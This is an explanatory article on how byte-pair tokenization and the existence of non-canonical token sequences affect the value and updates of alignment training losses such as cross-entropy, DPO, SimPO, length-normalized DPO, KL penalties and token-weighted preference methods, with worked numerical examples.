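# How tokenization affects what token-level alignment training teaches language models

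## What is a tokenizer, and why can one text be cut into tokens in many ways?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is an entry in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary, and most entries are words or parts of words. The tokenizer converts between text and tokens. It encodes a user's message into tokens for the model to process, then decodes the tokens the model produces back into text. Meister (2026) observes in *TokEval* that developers choose the tokenizer before training begins, usually by a few rules of thumb such as vocabulary size, and seldom revisit the choice.

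After a long first round of training on raw text (pretraining), developers train the model again to answer helpfully and decline harmful requests. This later round, called alignment training, also works largely token by token, so the model learns from text divided by a method that somebody chose for other reasons.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method for compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to language because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and broke down on anything outside them. Their version merged characters. Newer versions usually start from bytes, the basic units of computer storage, since the 256 possible bytes are enough to write any text in any script. The procedure, as Foroutan,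 Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, set it out, runs like this:

1. Take the 256 bytes as the starting vocabulary and write the whole training corpus as a sequence of bytes.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the corpus.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and put it in place of the pair everywhere in the corpus.
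4. Return to step 2, and stop once the vocabulary has the size the developer wants.

The result is an ordered list of merges. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order. Suppose the first merge joins b and a into ba, and the second joins ba and b into bab. The string "babab" starts as b, a, b, a, b, becomes ba, ba, b after the first merge, and ends as ba, bab. The list doesn't change after training, so the same text is always encoded as the same tokens.

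Sennrich and colleagues published a short program with a toy corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The program first merges e with s, a pair that occurs nine times, as often as any other pair. It then merges es with t, est with the end-of-word marker, l with o, and lo with w. After ten merges, "newest" is a single token, while "widest" is still split into three, as wi, d and est. An English speaker sees the same structure in both words, an adjective plus the superlative ending, but the program splits them differently because it uses only counts, and "newest" occurs twice as often as "widest".

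The algorithm uses those counts to compress the corpus. Every merge shortens the corpus by one token per replacement, so taking the most frequent pair each time is a greedy attempt to write the corpus in as few tokens as possible for a given vocabulary size. No step checks for meaning, but the tokens often have some because frequent strings tend to be words, stems and endings. This was part of the original hope. Of 100 rare German words that Sennrich and colleagues looked at, 56 were compounds that a translator could work out from their parts. Most tokenizers also have a hand-written rule that splits text at spaces before counting, which keeps merges inside words, but that rule is also based on spelling.

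A language's share of the vocabulary also roughly follows its share of the training corpus. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) trained a tokenizer for Indian languages on data that was 38% English and 1.3% Gujarati. English made up 33% of the resulting vocabulary and Gujarati 2.4%. A language that is scarce in the corpus gets few long tokens of its own, so its words are split into more pieces.

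Most current vocabularies have between 100,000 and 260,000 entries. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 100,352 for IBM's Granite 4.1, 163,840 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 204,800 for Mistral's trillion-parameter model, 248,320 for Qwen3.8 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 4. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card gives 201,088 for a byte-pair tokenizer that extends the one in GPT-4o.

### The same text in different tokens

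When byte-pair encoding joins two tokens into a longer one, the two shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, so the same text can be cut in more than one way. Dong and Qin (2026) point out in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, an open model family, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens as well. The single letters are also tokens. The table shows a longer example from *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026), with slashes between tokens and ␣ for a space.

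| Text | Canonical tokenization | Non-canonical tokenizations |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | T / he; T / h / e |
| Hotwire a car | Hot / wire / ␣a / ␣car | H / ot / w / ire / ␣a / ␣c / ar |

The canonical tokenization of a text is the token sequence the encoder produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. Retokenization means replacing one token sequence with another that decodes to the same text.

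Decoding is many-to-one because each token stands for a fixed string of bytes, and the decoder joins those strings with nothing in between. The single token "The" and the two tokens "T" and "he" therefore decode to the same bytes. Encoding a text and then decoding it returns the same text, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result returns the canonical sequence, which may differ from the original sequence.

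A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide the string. "Hotwire a car" has 13 characters and can be divided in up to 4,096 ways. Many of these are not allowed because every piece must be in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but the number of allowed divisions still grows exponentially with length.

Two measures describe how finely a tokenizer cuts:

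fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

bytes per token = number of bytes ÷ number of tokens

The canonical version of "Hotwire a car" has four tokens for three words and 13 bytes, so its fertility is 1.33 tokens per word and it averages 3.25 bytes per token. The seven-token version has a fertility of 2.33 and averages 1.86 bytes per token. Rana and colleagues measured fertilities of 1.33 to 1.39 and averages of 4.4 to 4.6 bytes per token for ordinary English with the tokenizers of Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4.

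Fertility and bytes per token are both hard to compare across languages. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, note that fertility depends on a definition of "word", and no definition works for every language. For example, Chinese puts no spaces between words, and Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". Bytes per token doesn't require a definition of "word", but scripts differ in how many bytes they use for the same content. Arnett and colleagues instead count the tokens each language needs for translations of the same text.

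### The probability of a text

A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences. For a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the model's prediction for one token given all the earlier ones. Because several sequences decode to the same text, the probability of the text x itself, its string probability, is a sum:

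P(x) = Σ P(t), over every token sequence t that decodes to x.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" has four tokenizations (cab; ca / b; c / ab; c / a / b), and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

In practice, nearly everyone scores only the canonical sequence. Pretraining and most later training show the model only canonical sequences, so it should assign little probability to the others, though never exactly zero. There are exponentially many of these other sequences, too many to add up, so researchers usually estimate their total probability by importance sampling. They draw some tokenizations at random, divide the model's probability for each by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

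In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) did this for models they had trained on English and German news, using 128 tokenizations per document. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Counting the other tokenizations lowered perplexity from 22.62 to 22.56 on held-out English news. On scientific abstracts, which were unlike anything in the training data, the improvement reached 1.9%. They also found that when a word recurs in a document but is split into different tokens, the model predicts it much less well than when the tokens match, although it still treats the two versions as related.

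Chirkova and colleagues extended the measurement to GPT-2 and BLOOM, which use byte-pair encoding. Including the non-canonical sequences improved log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) by less than 0.5% in most cases, such as 0.45% for GPT-2 on Wikipedia and 0.10% for BLOOM on French. The improvement was larger, between 1% and 2%, on Twitter posts, transcribed speeches, Basque and Urdu. In the Wikipedia text, nine in ten words had more than a 99.9% chance of being split in the canonical way. The exceptions were words like "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine".

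These gaps are small, but they are measured per character, so they add up over a long text. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character. Over a passage of 1,000 characters, that is 5 bits, or a factor of 32 in probability, so at that average rate the canonical sequence would hold only about 3% of the passage's total probability. The other 97% would be mostly on sequences that differ from it at one or two rare words. The shortcut is harmless for comparing how well models predict text, but the canonical sequence does not necessarily hold almost all the probability of a long answer. Both models are also old and small by present standards, with 126 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

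### Three kinds of alignment training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with answers they consider good, some written by people and some by other models. They then train the model to predict each answer, one token at a time, given the request.

In preference training, a person or a model compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

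In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and each answer gets a score, called the reward. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum or runs code, or from a second model trained to predict human judgments. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable.

All three adjust the model by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from what the developers want. With a per-token loss, the training program computes a value at each token and then combines these values over the answer. The basic form is −log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), which is large when the model gave the token a low probability. Its average over tokens depends on how many tokens there are, so *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, reports results in bits per byte of text and says that comparing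 perplexities from different tokenizers is meaningless.

A refusal, such as declining to explain how to hotwire a car, is a sequence of tokens with a probability, like any other answer. Developers can use it as the target answer in supervised fine-tuning, mark it as the chosen answer in a pair, or give it a high reward. They don't need a separate loss for safety, so any effect segmentation has on these losses can also apply to refusals.

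Yet the people and programs that supply the training signal work on text. An annotator choosing between two answers reads words, and a program that checks a sum looks at the digits. Dong and Qin describe a case where the tokens change but the text and the reward stay the same. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning writes "The" as two tokens, "T" and "he". If the training software keeps only the decoded text and encodes it again, it computes the loss on the single token "The", which the model never produced.

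Some evidence suggests that such differences matter. Meister cites a causal estimate by Lesci and colleagues (2025) that a string can become up to 17 times as probable when the vocabulary holds it as one token instead of two. That result concerns what models learn about text in general. The narrower question for alignment training is what the choice of tokens adds to what the model learns when people write, compare and reward text rather than tokens.

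## Which training losses change when the same text is cut differently?

Two models can use different tokenizers but give every text the same probability. A loss has value invariance if it has the same value for both models. It has update invariance if a training step on the same text also changes both models' probabilities over texts in the same way. A loss's formula shows whether it has value invariance. Several common losses do, at least approximately, but update invariance is much harder to achieve.

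### Sums and means over tokens

Taking logarithms turns the chain rule for a token sequence into a sum:

log P(t₁, …, tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each token's log-probability is the log-probability of the sequence up to and including that token minus the log-probability of the sequence before it. The sum telescopes: everything cancels except the log-probability of the whole sequence, so where the text is cut makes no difference to the total. Suppose one model writes "The" as a single token with probability 0.06, which has a natural logarithm of −2.81. Another model writes "T" with probability 0.1 and then "he" with probability 0.6, which gives −2.30 − 0.51 = −2.81. The mean per token does change, from −2.81 to −1.41, because the same total is divided by two tokens instead of one.

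There is a catch, which is that the sum gives the probability of one token sequence and not the string probability. For the canonical sequence,

log P(canonical sequence) = log P(text) + log P(canonical sequence | text).

The last term is zero if the model puts all of the text's probability on the canonical sequence, and negative otherwise. Wolf and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers tokenizers that cut text at random. On average, the token-level loss equals the text-level loss, plus the entropy (randomness) of the tokenizer, plus the KL divergence between the tokenizer's distribution over cuts and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. An ordinary tokenizer always cuts the same text the same way, so its entropy is zero. If a training program cut "The" in two half the time, even a perfect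 model's average loss would be higher by log 2, or about 0.69, for each "The".

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, look at the same gap across all texts. If you score every text by its canonical sequence, the probabilities add up to less than one. They call this total the canonicality rate, Z, and prove that removing the non-canonical sequences and rescaling the rest brings the model closer to the true distribution by exactly −log Z. At Z = 0.9, that is about 0.11.

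A summed log-probability depends almost entirely on the text when nearly all the probability is on canonical token sequences. That condition holds well for ordinary text of moderate length, and less well for long texts full of rare words. A mean over tokens depends on how the text is cut even when all the probability is on canonical sequences.

### Cross-entropy and the weight of an answer in a batch

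Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy. For a request q and an answer y of n tokens, the summed loss is

L(y) = −Σ log P(tⱼ | q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) = −log P(y | q),

which has value invariance. But training programs average over a batch of answers, and they do it in different ways. Suppose two answers have the same meaning but take 100 and 230 tokens. A mean over all the tokens in the batch has 330 terms, and 230 of them come from the longer answer, so it gets 70% of the weight. A mean of per-answer means gives it half.

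These percentages treat every token as equally important, which is misleading when the extra tokens come from finer cutting. In terms of the summed losses L₁ (100 tokens) and L₂ (230 tokens), the two averages are

mean over all tokens = (L₁ + L₂) ÷ 330

mean of per-answer means = L₁ ÷ 200 + L₂ ÷ 460.

Averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch of two answers divides both answers' losses by the same total token count. Splitting one answer into more tokens therefore shrinks the loss of the whole batch but doesn't change the answers' relative influence. Averaging within each answer first, and then across answers, means that splitting one answer into more tokens reduces only that answer's influence.

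The effect of the extra tokens depends on how predictable they are. If the 230 tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as the 100, L₂ is 2.3 times L₁ and the finely cut answer supplies 70% of the batch mean. If the extra tokens are mostly predictable ends of words, L₁ and L₂ are about equal. The two answers then contribute about equally to the batch mean, but the finely cut answer supplies only about 30% of the mean of means.

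Even the shared divisor can cause some trouble, because training programs often split a batch into micro-batches that fit in memory. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, uses a fine-tuning loss averaged over the assistant's tokens in each micro-batch. An answer therefore has less influence when the other answers in its micro-batch are cut into more tokens, because its loss is divided by a larger total.

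The mean of means is also common in reinforcement learning. GRPO is a method that samples a group of answers to each request and compares their rewards. Its gradient, as given in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), averages over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group.

### Preference losses that add

The best-known preference loss is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize

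average reward − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref).

Here P is the model in training, P_ref is a frozen copy from before the training, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds P near P_ref. They show that the best possible model satisfies

r(q, y) = β log [P(y | q) ÷ P_ref(y | q)] + a term that depends only on q,

where r is the reward. They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption under which an annotator prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in rewards), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The term that depends only on q cancels in the difference. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

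DPO = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | q) ÷ P_ref(y⁺ | q)] − β log [P(y⁻ | q) ÷ P_ref(y⁻ | q)] ).

The derivation doesn't involve tokens. Programs add over tokens to compute each log-ratio, but only to get the probability of the whole answer, so the loss has value invariance under the canonical approximation. The approximation also causes less error in this loss than in cross-entropy, because each answer's probability under P is divided by its probability under P_ref. If the canonical sequence holds 80% of an answer's probability in both, the 80% cancels. An error remains only if training changes that share.

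The same is true of other losses that use whole-answer log-probabilities. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares several of these, including IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic function with a square, and CPO, which drops the reference model. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares 33 methods algebraically and finds that ten, including DPO, reduce to one canonical form, although some of the ten were derived from game theory.

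### Preference losses that divide

Meng and colleagues' own method, SimPO, drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's number of tokens:

SimPO = −log σ( (β ÷ n⁺) log P(y⁺ | q) − (β ÷ n⁻) log P(y⁻ | q) − γ ),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the token counts and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides in the same way. The reward for an answer becomes

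r(q, y) = (1 ÷ n) Σ log [P(tⱼ | q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) ÷ P_ref(tⱼ | q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)],

and the loss is −log σ( β [r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)] ).

Dividing by token count can reverse which answer the model appears to favour. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −10, and two tokenizers split the answers as follows.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in chosen answer | 12 | 8 |
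| Tokens in rejected answer | 8 | 10 |
| Mean log-probability, chosen | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Mean log-probability, rejected | −1.25 | −1.00 |
| Summed margin | −2 | −2 |
| Per-token margin | +0.25 | −0.50 |

The rejected answer has the higher summed log-probability under both tokenizers. The mean log-probability per token is higher for the chosen answer under A, but higher for the rejected answer under B. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss is 0.97 under A and 2.13 under B. The pair's weight in the gradient, before the division by token counts, is about 42% larger under B.

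That division also changes which answer training pushes harder. A one-unit change in an answer's log-probability changes the margin by β divided by that answer's token count. SimPO therefore pushes the rejected answer down 1.5 times as hard as it pushes the chosen one up under A, but pushes the chosen answer up 1.25 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down under B. DPO pushes both answers equally hard under either tokenization.

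The chosen answer's log-probability is 1.2 times the rejected one's, so the sign flips only if the length ratio n⁺ ÷ n⁻ is above 1.2 under one tokenizer and below 1.2 under the other. Here the ratios are 1.5 and 0.8. With real tokenizers, the ratio should barely change if both answers are ordinary English prose, because a new tokenizer should lengthen or shorten them by about the same factor. Flips are more likely when only one answer contains text that the tokenizers split very differently, such as code, long numbers or a second language.

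*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests whether language models prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject, including cases where the singular form takes two tokens and the plural takes one. After early training, the two-token form always had a higher mean log-probability than the one-token form, regardless of which was grammatical. The likely reason is that the second piece of a word is easy to predict from the first. For example, if the first piece has a log-probability of −8 and the second −0.1, the sum is −8.1 but the mean is about −4. SimPO scores an answer by its mean log-probability per token, so words split into more tokens can raise the score without making the text more probable.

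In length-normalized DPO, an easy token usually has a log-ratio near zero, so extra easy tokens act like a smaller β and pull the reward towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. With β = 5, a 200-token answer's summed log-ratio is multiplied by 0.025. If another tokenizer cuts the same answer into 400 tokens, the multiplier is 0.0125, and the summed log-ratio must change twice as much to satisfy a given preference. Since β holds the model near its reference, training lets the model move further from its reference on finely cut text.

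Other losses also depend on token counts. RRHF compares mean per-token log-probabilities directly, while ORPO converts the mean to a probability and uses its odds. R-DPO keeps DPO's summed log-ratios but adds α(n⁺ − n⁻) to the margin to counter length bias. In the example above, this term adds 4α to the margin under tokenizer A and subtracts 2α under B.

Dividing by token count remains common. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall. The institute kept it for later models, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists it with β = 5. *Limite 1B* (2026) gives the same formula and β. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies the normalized loss to several other open models, including Apertus and SmolLM. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized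 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divide by a count that includes the end-of-answer token, and *TAB-PO* (2026), which gives tokens different weights, divides by the total weight. Standard DPO still usually means the sum, though. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both, and describes the sum as the standard setting and the division as the OLMo one.

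### Why divide, and would bytes do as well?

Developers divide a text's summed log-probability by its number of tokens because the sum is biased by length. Longer texts usually have lower sums, since each token's log-probability is zero or negative. Meng and colleagues argue that when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, a loss based on the undivided sum has to inflate the probability of long sequences to rank the chosen answer higher. When they removed the division from SimPO, the model produced long, repetitive text. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

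DPO is less vulnerable because its reference model also assigns low probability to long answers, so the ratio cancels part of the effect. Meng and colleagues computed the rank correlation between an answer's mean log-probability and its length. It was 0.59 for DPO, between 0.34 for SimPO and 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length. These measurements don't support the claim in *When Data is the Algorithm* that DPO is "inherently length-normalized".

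*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses 447 preference pairs meant to teach style, 378 of them for training. It normalizes for length because a model could otherwise satisfy the preferences through length alone.

Dividing by length has produced mixed results. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a regularized form of length-normalized DPO scored 81.2% on the first version of AlpacaEval with an OLMo model, against 79.6% for DPO, but was about 0.4 points behind DPO with Mistral and Llama models. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding the division to a method that weights tokens lowered scores on two of the paper's benchmarks. According to the paper, the division effectively reduces β, so a larger β might have recovered some of the drop. Khorasani and colleagues' method reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval,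 against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. This gain may not come from length division alone, because the method also uses information about how strongly annotators preferred an answer, and SimPO, which also divides by length, scored lowest.

The arguments for dividing the reward by length don't require counting tokens. Token count is used as a proxy for the length of the text, which can be measured directly. *Limite 1B* explains its choice by noting that with a summed reward, "the margin grows with the number of tokens". That is true when the extra tokens come from extra text, but cutting the same text more finely leaves the telescoping sum unchanged, so there is no bias to correct.

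If the chosen answer above has 54 bytes and the rejected one 40, their scores per byte are −0.222 and −0.250, and the margin is +0.028 under both tokenizers. Dividing by bytes would give SimPO or length-normalized DPO value invariance. The developer would have to raise β by a factor of about 4.5 for English, because an English token holds roughly 4.5 bytes.

Experiments on related problems don't clearly favour dividing log-probabilities by the number of tokens, characters or bytes. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) scored multiple-choice answers by log-probability per character and per token. Dividing by characters often gave better results on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, but dividing by tokens worked better for some of the fine-tuned models. *SimCT* (2026) trained a Gemma 2 model to imitate a Qwen2.5 model that has a different tokenizer, and compared ways of dividing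 the log-probabilities of short units of text. The average score over four mathematics and coding benchmarks was 32.0 with no division, 32.8 when dividing by tokens and 32.2 when dividing by bytes. Dividing by tokens gave the highest score on all four, but the margins were small and the comparison covered one pair of models. Neither experiment trained on preference pairs, so they don't show what would happen in SimPO or DPO.

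Measuring length in bytes also introduces a bias, because some scripts need two or three bytes per character. Counting characters avoids this, but a character carries very different amounts of meaning in Chinese and English. These differences matter less within a preference pair, since both answers are usually in the same language, but they still change the effective β between pairs in different languages.

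### Does a word in more pieces pay a higher KL penalty?

Many reinforcement-learning programs subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as in the objective from which DPO is derived, and compute it token by token. Splitting a word into four tokens instead of one does not by itself quadruple the penalty.

Every token sequence t decodes to exactly one text y, so P(t) = P(y) × P(t | y), and the same holds for the reference model. Therefore

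log [P(t) ÷ P_ref(t)] = log [P(y) ÷ P_ref(y)] + log [P(t | y) ÷ P_ref(t | y)].

Averaging both sides over sequences drawn from P gives

KL over token sequences = KL over texts + average KL between the models' distributions over tokenizations of each text.

The KL divergence between two models over token sequences equals their KL over texts plus the expected KL between their distributions over tokenizations of a given text. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states in its general form. The tokenization term can't be negative, so the KL over token sequences is never smaller than the KL over texts. If both models put all their probability on canonical sequences, the two KLs are equal, however many tokens each word is split into.

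The penalty for a sequence is also the expected sum of the penalties at its tokens, as *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives step by step. Splitting a word into pieces therefore divides one penalty among them. For example, suppose a language has only four texts, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.25. If each text is one token, the KL is 0.106. If each letter is a token, both models give *a* a probability of 0.5 as the first letter, so the first token contributes nothing. The second contributes 0.020 after *a* and 0.193 after *b*, which averages to 0.106. Using letters as tokens leaves the total unchanged but halves the mean per token.

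Splitting text into more tokens can raise the total KL only if training changes how the model splits its own text. For example, if the reference model writes "The" as "T" and "he" 0.1% of the time and the trained model does so 5% of the time, this difference adds 0.15 to the KL for each "The", even though the text reads the same. If training doesn't change how the model splits text, a higher total in one language means that training changed the probabilities of texts in that language more.

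Per-token KL limits allow a model to drift more on the same text when that text is cut into more tokens. With a limit of 0.01 per token, the total allowed KL is 1 if an answer is cut into 100 tokens and 2.3 if the same answer is cut into 230.

### Equal losses, different updates

A loss can have the same value under two tokenizers and still train the model differently. At the first step of length-normalized DPO, for example, the model and its reference are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair under every tokenizer. But the gradient still depends on the token counts, so it weights the chosen and rejected answers differently under tokenizer A than under tokenizer B.

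Summing instead of averaging removes that problem but doesn't give update invariance. Dong and Qin prove this for a simplified model that stores its predictions in tables, and the four texts above illustrate the proof. Both versions of the model give ab a probability of 0.3, one as a single token and the other as a (0.5) followed by b (0.6), so they have the same cross-entropy on ab. Both versions then take a gradient step to make ab more probable.

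- With one token per text, all four texts are in the same table. The step raises the score of ab and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. Since ba is four times as probable as bb, it loses more, and for a step of size 1 the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 3.
- With one token per letter, there is a table for the first letter, one for what follows a, and one for what follows b. Training on ab never touches the table for what follows b, so the ratio of ba to bb stays at exactly 4.

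Reweighting the tokens can't fix this, because it can't change a table that the training text doesn't use. Dong and Qin prove that whenever ba and bb have different probabilities, the two versions agree only if neither is updated. This holds for division by length, clipping and any other way of scaling the update.

The proof covers a single sampled text, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a DPO pair. Let ab be the chosen answer and aa the rejected one. If each letter is a token, the updates to the shared first letter cancel, and the probability of starting with a stays at 50%. If each whole text is a token, a step of size 1 multiplies the odds of ab by e and divides those of aa by e, which raises the probability of starting with a to 64%, even though the loss and the preference are the same.

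The proof doesn't apply directly to a neural network, because the network shares its parameters across contexts, so training on ab would also affect what it predicts after b. But sharing parameters wouldn't make the two updates equal in general.

The table lists the losses by what determines their value, assuming that nearly all the probability is on canonical sequences. A "yes" means only that the loss's value doesn't change when the same text is cut differently.

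| Loss or penalty | What its value depends on | Value-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, summed over each answer | Probability of the text | Yes |
| Cross-entropy, mean over all tokens in a batch | Probability of the texts; total tokens in the batch | No, but all answers share one divisor |
| Cross-entropy, mean of per-answer means | Probability of each text; its own token count | No |
| DPO, IPO | Probability of the texts under the model and its reference | Yes |
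| CPO | Probability of the texts | Yes |
| R-DPO | As DPO, plus the difference in token counts | No |
| SimPO, RRHF, ORPO | Probability of each text; its token count | No |
| Length-normalized DPO | As DPO, plus each answer's token count | No, except before the first step |
| SimPO or DPO divided by bytes or characters | Probability of the texts; their written length | Yes |
| Total KL penalty | Probabilities of texts under the model and its reference | Yes |
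| Mean KL penalty per token | Total KL; number of tokens | No |

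## What do token weights, masks and position rules select?

DPO counts every token of an answer equally, which a person comparing two answers would not do. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give the example of a rejected answer that reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city". Only one word is wrong, but DPO pushes down all of them. Several methods therefore multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, write the resulting margin between the chosen and the rejected answer as

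margin = Σ wᵢ⁺ ℓᵢ⁺ − Σ wⱼ⁻ ℓⱼ⁻,

where ℓ is log [P ÷ P_ref] for one token and w is that token's weight. DPO sets every w to 1, and dividing by length sets every w to 1 ÷ n. A mask is a weight that is either 0 or 1, and a position rule makes the weight depend on how far into the answer the token comes.

People usually choose a weight because of a fact about a word or a claim, but the program applies it to tokens. In the example, "Sydney" is the mistake whether the tokenizer keeps it as one token or splits it into "Syd" and "ney".

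### When a weighted sum ignores the tokenizer

Suppose someone divides an answer into spans s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, which are stretches of characters chosen without looking at any tokenizer, and gives span k the weight Wₖ. If every token lies inside a single span and takes that span's weight, the terms can be grouped by span:

Σ wⱼ log P(tⱼ | q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) = Σ Wₖ log P(sₖ | q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁).

The log-probabilities telescope within each span, just as they do over a whole answer when all the weights are equal. No tokens remain on the right-hand side, so the weighted sum has value invariance under three conditions:

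- The weights belong to spans of text.
- The weight is constant within each span.
- No token crosses from one span into another.

Two models can give the same probability to a whole text but different probabilities to a span within it. Suppose a model that writes single letters gives a 30% chance to "c", "a", "r" as the next three letters, then an 80% chance to a space. It gives the whole word "car" a 24% chance, the same as a model that writes whole words. The letter model's 30% also covers "cars" and "carpet", which it rules out only when it writes the space. If "car" has weight 2 and the text after it has weight 1, the letter model's weighted sum is 2 log 0.30 + log 0.80 = −2.63, and the word model's is 2 log 0.24 = −2.85. Counting the space as part of the word it ends gives the space weight 2 as well, which makes the sums equal.

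Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) come close to meeting the conditions in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They train translation models with xCOMET, a program that marks the errors in a translation as minor, major or critical. xCOMET and the translation models have different tokenizers, so the marks are transferred through plain text. Each word gets a reward based on the severity of its error, and every token in the word gets that same reward. In the simpler of their two training methods, the objective is the sum of reward times log-probability over the tokens, so a wrong word's log-probability gets the same weight whether the word is one token or four.

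Extending the marks to whole words matters because a marked span could otherwise end inside a token. If xCOMET marked only the wrong ending of "walks" and the tokenizer treated "walks" as one token, that token would lie in two spans, and no single weight would be right for both parts.

Dividing by the number of tokens would make the training signal depend again on how the tokenizer splits words. Take a ten-word translation with nine correct words, each with reward 1 and log-probability −1, and one wrong word with reward −1 and log-probability −3. The sum is −9 + 3 = −6 however the tokenizer splits the wrong word. The mean is −0.60 if each word is one token, but −0.46 if the wrong word is four tokens, so splitting that one word weakens the training signal from all ten words by 23%. Dividing by the total of the weights doesn't help, because a word split into four tokens adds its weight to that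 total four times.

Meeting the conditions gives value invariance only. As Dong and Qin's proof showed, no choice of weights makes the updates agree as well.

### Weights that come from probabilities

Human marks are expensive, so most preference methods compute their weights from a model's probabilities. Zeng and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with TDPO, which treats an answer as a series of decisions, one per token. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, restate the score that TDPO gives to each token as

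score = β log [P(token) ÷ P_ref(token)] + β KL(P_ref ‖ P),

where the KL divergence compares the two models' predictions over the whole vocabulary at that position. TDPO leaves the weights at 1, and its log-ratios telescope as in DPO. The KL terms do not, because they follow one particular text and don't average over everything the model might have written.

The earlier KL example shows the effect. The model assigns the texts *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reference model assigns each 0.25. In this case, *ab* is the chosen answer, *ba* is the rejected one, and β = 1. If each text is one token, both answers have the same KL term, 0.122, so the terms cancel and leave DPO's margin of −0.29. If each letter is a token, the KL term is 0.020 after *a* and 0.223 after *b*, and the margin becomes −0.49.

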